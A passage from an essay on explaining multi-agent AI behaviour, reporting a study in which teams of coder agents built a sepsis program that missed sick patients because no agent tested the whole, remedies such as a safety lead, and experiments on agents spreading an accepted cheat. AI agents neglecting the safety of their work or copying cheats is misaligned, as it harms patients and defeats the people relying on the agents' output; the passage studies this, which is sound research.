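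Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. The name alone would be what Ylikoski calls a label for a black box, so the team split the explanation into steps. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it.

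Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, they accounted for only 16%, a share that was not statistically significant.

The 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams but only observed who tested and fixed the program. Whatever led some agents to write a better program may also have led them to test it. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result in advance, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

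The remedies give more direct evidence, because the researchers did assign them at random. On the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead, one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file, raised the score by an average of 26.4 points. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap. That is what one would expect if shared responsibility was the problem. On the news task, however, a safety lead alone added only 1.5 points. The most reliable remedy on both tasks combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. On the sepsis task, the specification hardly affected testing or fixing, so the researchers think it made the coders' own decisions more cautious.

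The human label may still suggest the wrong process. A bystander may expect somebody else to help, while a coder agent may never run the complete program because its instructions cover only one piece. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. The steps they recorded would look much the same whether an agent expected another to run the program or was only keeping to its assigned task, so telling these apart requires evidence about what the agents represent.

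### What carries over

None of the five conditions requires the parts to be people. Researchers can explain a team's behavior by what its agents do, and each agent's behavior by the network inside it. Vaid's experiments help explain the spread of cheating by showing what agents do after they see an accepted cheat. Researchers would need to look inside the two models to explain why the label has this effect on GPT-5.6 Luna and not on Claude Opus 5.5.

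Sociologists can stop their explanations at the individual because everyday psychology is a fairly good guide to what people do with their beliefs and desires. Nobody has shown that it is an equally good guide to language models, so interpretability cannot adopt the same stopping point as easily. One reason to check is that the edited model directed tourists to Rome but could not name the tower they would find there.
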